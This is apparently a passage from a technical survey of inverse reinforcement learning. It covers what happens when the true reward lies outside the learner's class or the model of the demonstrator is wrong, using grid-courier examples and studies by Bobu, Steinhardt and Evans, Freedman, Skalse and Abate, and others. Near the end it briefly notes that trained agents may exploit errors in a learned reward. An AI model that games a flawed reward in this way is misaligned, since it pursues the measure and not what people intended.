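Hao and colleagues say they study what happens after someone has chosen a normalisation. If that normalisation is wrong, their method transfers the wrong reward more accurately. For example, setting the reward for no treatment to zero in every state would mean that, apart from what happens next, an untreated patient is equally well off whether healthy or dying.

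### When any equivalent reward will do

Comparing policies in the original environment doesn't require the true reward. Shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so all equivalent rewards give the same difference in return between two policies. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore uses $\log\pi$ as the reward for comparing policies and derives confidence intervals for the results.

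The same argument covers some changes to the expert's options. If the city closes a few streets and the remaining moves lead where they did before, $\log\pi$ is enough to predict a soft-optimal courier's new routes. It isn't generally enough if an existing move leads somewhere else or the discount factor changes. $\log\pi$ also has no entry for a new street.

### A test that would separate the remedies

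In most of the experiments above, the true reward fit the method's assumption. A more informative test would combine different kinds of reward with different changes to the environment. On the courier's grid, one simulated courier could be penalized for where it is, such as on grass with a parcel, and another for how it moves, such as walking north into the wind. Both could also stand still. The second courier would receive no penalty for this, but the first still would if it was on grass with a parcel.

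Every method would get the same number of trips by soft-optimal couriers, but the two-environment method would get half of its trips from a second map. The experimenters would then change the map, plan from scratch with each learned reward, and score the result by the true reward. One change would close some streets, and another would move the exit of a tunnel. With enough data, the theory predicts the following.

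| Learned reward | Streets closed, courier dislikes places | Tunnel exit moved, courier dislikes places | Tunnel exit moved, courier dislikes moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log\pi$ | Works | Fails | Fails |
| State-only reward (AIRL) | Works | Works | Fails |
| Standing still pays zero (GenPQR) | Works | Fails | Works |
| Two environments | Works | Works | Works |

The two-environment method works in every column only if the maps differ enough, and with few trips it might still do worse than a method with a slightly wrong assumption. The experimenters could vary how much the two maps differ to find out when trips on a second map become more useful than an assumption about the reward.

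## What happens when the true reward is outside the class

AIRL and GenPQR each fail in one column of that table because their reward classes exclude the true reward. Adding more of the original trips would not correct the error and would make the wrong answer look more certain.

Suppose a soft-optimal courier with $\alpha = 1$ repeatedly chooses between a road and an equally long route with one cell of grass. The true penalty for grass is 3 with a parcel and 0 without, so the courier takes the road on 95 percent of outward trips and 50 percent of return trips. The four-weight class has only one grass penalty for both directions. The best-fitting penalty is about 1, which predicts that the courier takes the road on 73 percent of trips in each direction, the average of the two true rates. The standard error of this estimate falls from about 0.5 after 10 round trips to about 0.05 after 1,000,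 so the learner assigns high confidence to a penalty that is too low for outward trips and too high for return trips.

Bayesian IRL has the same problem. The candidates' probabilities must add up to 1, so as data accumulate, the least bad candidate usually ends up with nearly all the probability.

### Estimating whether any candidate fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, proposed a way for a robot to notice this. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended it from physical corrections to full demonstrations. Most methods fix in advance how reliably the person chooses good actions. Bobu and colleagues infer this reliability, $\beta$, together with the reward weights. In terms of rewards (they use costs), this adds $\beta$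 to the maximum-entropy formula for a path $\zeta$ with feature totals $f_\zeta$:

$$P(\zeta\mid w,\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot f_\zeta}}{\sum_{\zeta'} e^{\beta\, w\cdot f_{\zeta'}}}, \qquad \|w\|=1.$$

The weights need a fixed length because doubling $w$ and halving $\beta$ would leave every probability unchanged. If some candidate explains the demonstration well, a high $\beta$ fits best. If none does, the person looks erratic under every candidate, so a low $\beta$ fits best. At $\beta = 0$ all paths are equally likely whatever the weights, so the demonstration doesn't change the robot's beliefs about the weights.

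In a test of this, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could represent preferences about efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It compared 19 weight vectors and nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100.

When people tried to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high reliability from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the probability was spread almost evenly over the weights and concentrated at the lowest values of $\beta$. But from a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and from one of these the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

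Something like a false alarm also occurred when the right reward was in the class. According to the robot's feature, the best way to keep the cup close to the table was to lower it to table height immediately and slide it along, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration of this kind gave no clear answer, although all 12 together did.

Corrections need a faster method, because the robot has to respond while it is moving. When a person pushes the arm, the robot works out how the push changes its features, then finds the smallest push that would have had the same effect. Its estimate is

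$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\big)},$$

where $u$ is the actual push, $u^*$ is the smallest equivalent one, $k$ is the number of dimensions of a push and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. A push of size 5 that brings the cup closer to the table, when a straight push of size 3 would have done the same, was probably about something else. If the smallest equivalent push had size 4.9, the estimate would be 16 times higher.

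The robot then updates its weights by

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, q\,\big(f_{\text{corrected}} - f_{\text{planned}}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $q$, between 0 and 1, reflects how likely it is that the correction concerned a feature the robot knows. Ordinary methods set $q = 1$. Bobu and colleagues learned how $\hat\beta$ relates to this likelihood from the corrections of 12 more people, whose intentions they knew because they had assigned them. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot knew the relevant feature ($p = 0.0017$).

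In a user study with 12 participants, the robot either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, it lacked the feature that the participant had to correct. In those tasks, the new method ended significantly closer to the desired feature values than the ordinary update ($p = 0.001$). The other tasks showed no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they didn't report that the robot completed or understood the task better, which is what one would expect from a method that mostly ignores corrections it can't explain. Both papers report this study, so it counts as evidence only once.

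### Asking for the missing feature

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working alongside someone should stop and ask for clarification when the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold for every candidate. The threshold needs calibrating for each task, because $\beta$ has no universal scale. They also suggest switching to a richer class then, but a single correction is far too little data to learn a new feature.

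The robot could get more from a demonstration of the feature by itself. For example, the person could move the cup from right beside their body to a safe distance, so that each point on the path is less objectionable than the one before. The robot can then fit a function $f$ to the ordering, using

$$P(s_i \text{ has more of the feature than } s_j) = \frac{e^{f(s_i)}}{e^{f(s_i)}+e^{f(s_j)}}$$

for every earlier state $s_i$ and later state $s_j$. A path of 20 states gives 190 such comparisons. The robot adds $f$ to its list of features and fits the weights again to the original demonstrations.

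This way of enlarging a class adds relatively little to the logarithm of its size. If the courier's answer adds the feature "grass and carrying" to the four-weight class, the logarithm rises from 9.6 to 12.0, less than for the six-weight class. But the person has to know what is missing, and the robot's sensors have to detect it. A low $\beta$ may also have a cause other than a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing reward from a wrong model of how people act.

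### The right reward class with the wrong model of the person

In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working gives her a reward of −1, and finishing gives her a reward $R$, which is slightly smaller the later she finishes. The observer has to infer $R$. The class contains every plausible value of this one number, so it includes the true reward.

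Alice waits until the last day. A rational person would either do the task on the first day or never do it, so a learner that assumes noisy optimality concludes that she doesn't care. After six days, it is very confident that $R$ is less than the cost of working. When she finally does the task, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise and its estimate jumps back to about where it started, so it has learned almost nothing about $R$ from nine days of observation.

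Steinhardt and Evans also fitted a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward loses value steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. Suppose Alice divides anything $d$ days away by $1+d$, and $R = 2.4$ arrives the day after she works. Working today is worth $-1 + 1.2 = 0.2$ to her, and working tomorrow seems to be worth $-0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3$. So she waits, and makes the same comparison the next day. On the last day the alternative is getting nothing, so she works. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that Alice didn't care.

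Observing more behaviour doesn't necessarily reveal such an error. In another of their examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A learner that infers the real goal could predict all 100, but if it is slightly wrong about the plan and mispredicts two days, it scores worse than the learner that got the goal wrong.

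Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect that understanding the goal would also improve predictions of the details, such as which chapters a student reads before an exam. But they note that in language modelling, models that treated text as a plain sequence of words long predicted it better than models built on grammatical structure. They suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, here the one for day 100. That seems right, but it requires some idea of the goal in advance.

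### Options the person never considered

A learner also has to assume what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both packs, it infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

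Such an error can reverse the inferred reward. Suppose the courier dislikes grass but knows only two routes, and takes the one that crosses 5 grass cells rather than 8. The learner thinks the options were routes with 0, 3 and 5 grass cells, and is deciding between a reward of −1 and +1 per grass cell, with $\beta = 1$. Given the courier's real options, the choice is 20 times as likely under −1 as under +1. Given the learner's list, it is 137 times as likely under +1 as under −1, because the courier seems to have picked the grassiest route.

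Freedman and colleagues classified these errors by how the two sets of options overlap and whether the person had access to the best option in either set. They tested 24 cases of each kind on small grids with lava. The table shows the average loss in return compared with a robot that knew the person's real options.

| Robot's assumed options | Was the best option open to the person? | Average loss |
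|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change the robot's behaviour. The high average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. Only in that row can the person's choice be the worst option on the robot's list, as in the courier example.

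Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. If the learner adds the 8-cell route to its list, the evidence that the courier likes grass falls from a factor of 137 to about 7. The error is much smaller, but the evidence still favors the wrong conclusion. The experiments used randomly generated sets of options, so the averages don't show how often the options real people overlook cause errors.

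### How small an error can matter

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the model of the expert are harmless, given unlimited data. No error is harmless if the learner assumes an exactly optimal expert. The Boltzmann model still leads to a reward with the right optimal policies if the real expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the reward must rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong $\beta$, and the soft-optimal model tolerates only a wrong entropy weight. A wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities remove the guarantee for essentially every standard model.

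These results require an exact match, so they don't show whether a small error does only a little harm. Skalse and Abate (2024) answered this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* by defining a distance between rewards. They first remove everything from each reward that doesn't affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping. They then scale what remains to length 1 and take half the distance between the results. The final distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when their rankings are opposite.

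They prove that if the class is unrestricted and the behavioural model is continuous, as the Boltzmann and soft-optimal models are, then arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy can lead to an inferred reward at a distance of nearly 1 from the true one. For example, a soft-optimal courier takes the road 50.25 percent of the time with a grass penalty of 0.01 and 49.75 percent of the time with a grass bonus of 0.01, so opposite rewards produce almost the same behaviour.

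Even in this worst case, the courier loses little if the learner gets the sign wrong, because the courier barely cares about grass. If the courier takes the road 95.3 percent of the time and the learner estimates 94.3 percent, the inferred penalty changes only from 3.0 to 2.8.

The result for discount factors is more worrying. Skalse and Abate show that any difference between the learner's and the expert's discount factors rules out a guarantee of a distance below 0.5. Suppose the learner assumes 0.90 and the expert uses 0.91. The learner can add a shaping term $c(s) - 0.90\,c(s')$ to its reward without affecting the fit. For an agent that discounts at 0.91, this term equals harmless shaping plus $0.01\,c(s')$. In the two-state example, where choosing B was better by 1, setting $c(B) = -200$ and $c(A) = 0$ adds a penalty of 2 for going to B, which reverses the preference.

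However, the courier's six-weight class normally excludes such rewards, so this failure can't occur there. Skalse and Abate mention restricting the class as a possible remedy, but say this isn't straightforward because the class must still contain the true reward.

### A courier with a false belief

A small class therefore protects against some errors in the model of the person and makes a bad fit easier to notice, but it is more likely to exclude the true reward. A large class probably includes the true reward, but it also includes rewards that explain the person's mistakes as preferences. In the extreme case, the log-policy reward fits any mistake perfectly. Bobu and colleagues say that some reward in an expressive class may always explain the input, so the robot needs many varied demonstrations to detect that something is wrong.

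Consider two couriers who avoid grass when carrying a parcel. The first finds soft ground tiring with a heavy load, which amounts to a penalty of 3 per cell. The second doesn't mind grass, but believes that with a parcel, one step in ten on it ends in a fall. A fall would carry a penalty of 30, so the expected penalty is also 3 per cell. The grass is actually safe. If we ignore what happens after a fall, the two couriers follow the same routes.

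With the four-weight class, the learner fits both couriers badly, and a reliability estimate may reveal this. If the designer then adds "grass and carrying", the fit becomes excellent in both cases and the warning disappears. The new feature is what the class lacked for the first courier, but for the second it turns a false belief into a preference. A robot that plans with the learned reward will then take detours that the second courier would consider pointless if they knew the facts. Starting with the six-weight class or the free table would have given the same wrong answer without any warning.

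Steinhardt and Evans give similar cases. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed may seem to have wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects.

### Inferring the mistakes as well

One remedy is to infer the person's biases and beliefs together with the reward, as Steinhardt and Evans did with Alice. This worked because they considered only two kinds of planner, noisily optimal and hyperbolically discounting. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that, without such a restriction, choosing the simplest combination of planner and reward that explains the behaviour isn't enough to infer the reward.

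Suppose a planner and reward reproduce the courier's routes. If we reverse the sign of the reward and assume that the courier tries to minimise it, the behaviour is identical and the description is hardly any longer. The routes also fit a courier who follows them by habit and has no preferences. This explanation can't be much more complicated than the true one, because a full description of the true planner and reward already determines the routes. Simplicity therefore gives no good reason to prefer the true planner and reward, however many trips the learner observes.

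The theorem doesn't rule out joint inference with added assumptions, for instance that the courier does better than chance or has one of a few known biases. But those assumptions can't be inferred from the behaviour.

Supervised Reward Inference, a method from Schwarzer and colleagues, gets this information from its training data, which pairs behaviour with true rewards. It never models the person's planning, so it can learn from behaviour that isn't an attempt to do the task. In one test, a simulated arm only gestured towards the place where an object should go. Agents trained on the inferred reward averaged 0.82 for progress towards the goal, compared with 0.90 for agents trained on the true reward, on a scale where 1 means being at the goal throughout. GAIL, AIRL and direct copying made no progress.

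In a harder test, the arm drew a circle around a wrong position that was related to the right one by a fixed rule. For simple reaching tasks, the method scored 0.50 with 8,000 labelled states and 0.93 with 12.8 million. Picking up and placing an object needed more data, and the method scored only 0.02 with 8,000 states. Schwarzer and colleagues found that the labelled states have to cover every region the agent might explore, or the agent may exploit errors in the learned reward.

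These results are impressive, since the behaviour would mislead any method that assumes near-optimality. However, programs generated all of the demonstrations, and the new demonstrations in each test followed the same rule as the training examples. As with the cyclist who likes grass, a courier unlike those in the training data could mislead the method. Labels are another difficulty, because a person's own values are much harder to label than a stated goal that an experimenter pays them to pursue. The optimality proof also assumes that the model can represent the right answer, so a reward outside the class is still a problem.

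### Data that would tell the two couriers apart

An observer can't tell the two couriers apart from recordings of ordinary trips, because both do the same thing on every map with the same kind of grass. To distinguish them, the observer would have to change what the courier knows or what is at stake, or ask a question that doesn't depend on the courier's predictions.

| Test | Courier who finds grass tiring | Courier who expects to fall |
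|---|---|---|
| Show that the grass is safe | Still avoids it | Starts to cross it |
| Supply an equally heavy parcel, with no cost for a fall | Still avoids it | Crosses it |
| Ask how often a step on grass ends in a fall | "Almost never" | "About one in ten" |
| Offer two complete trips, both guaranteed to end safely | Prefers the road | Has no preference |

The same approach works for other biases. If Alice knows that she procrastinates and cares about the paper, she may welcome a binding deadline on day 2, whereas someone who doesn't care has no reason to accept one. The observer can test whether someone overlooked an option by pointing it out and seeing if they switch to it.

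When the learner estimates a low $\beta$, an experimenter can look for the reason by varying one thing at a time. Moving the laptop or the person while keeping the task equally easy would show whether the demonstrators are responding to a feature that the robot lacks. Keeping the objects in place while giving the demonstrators more practice, more time or a list of the possible paths would show whether the problem is in how they choose. If the model fits better in the second test, adding features to the reward would probably have been a mistake.
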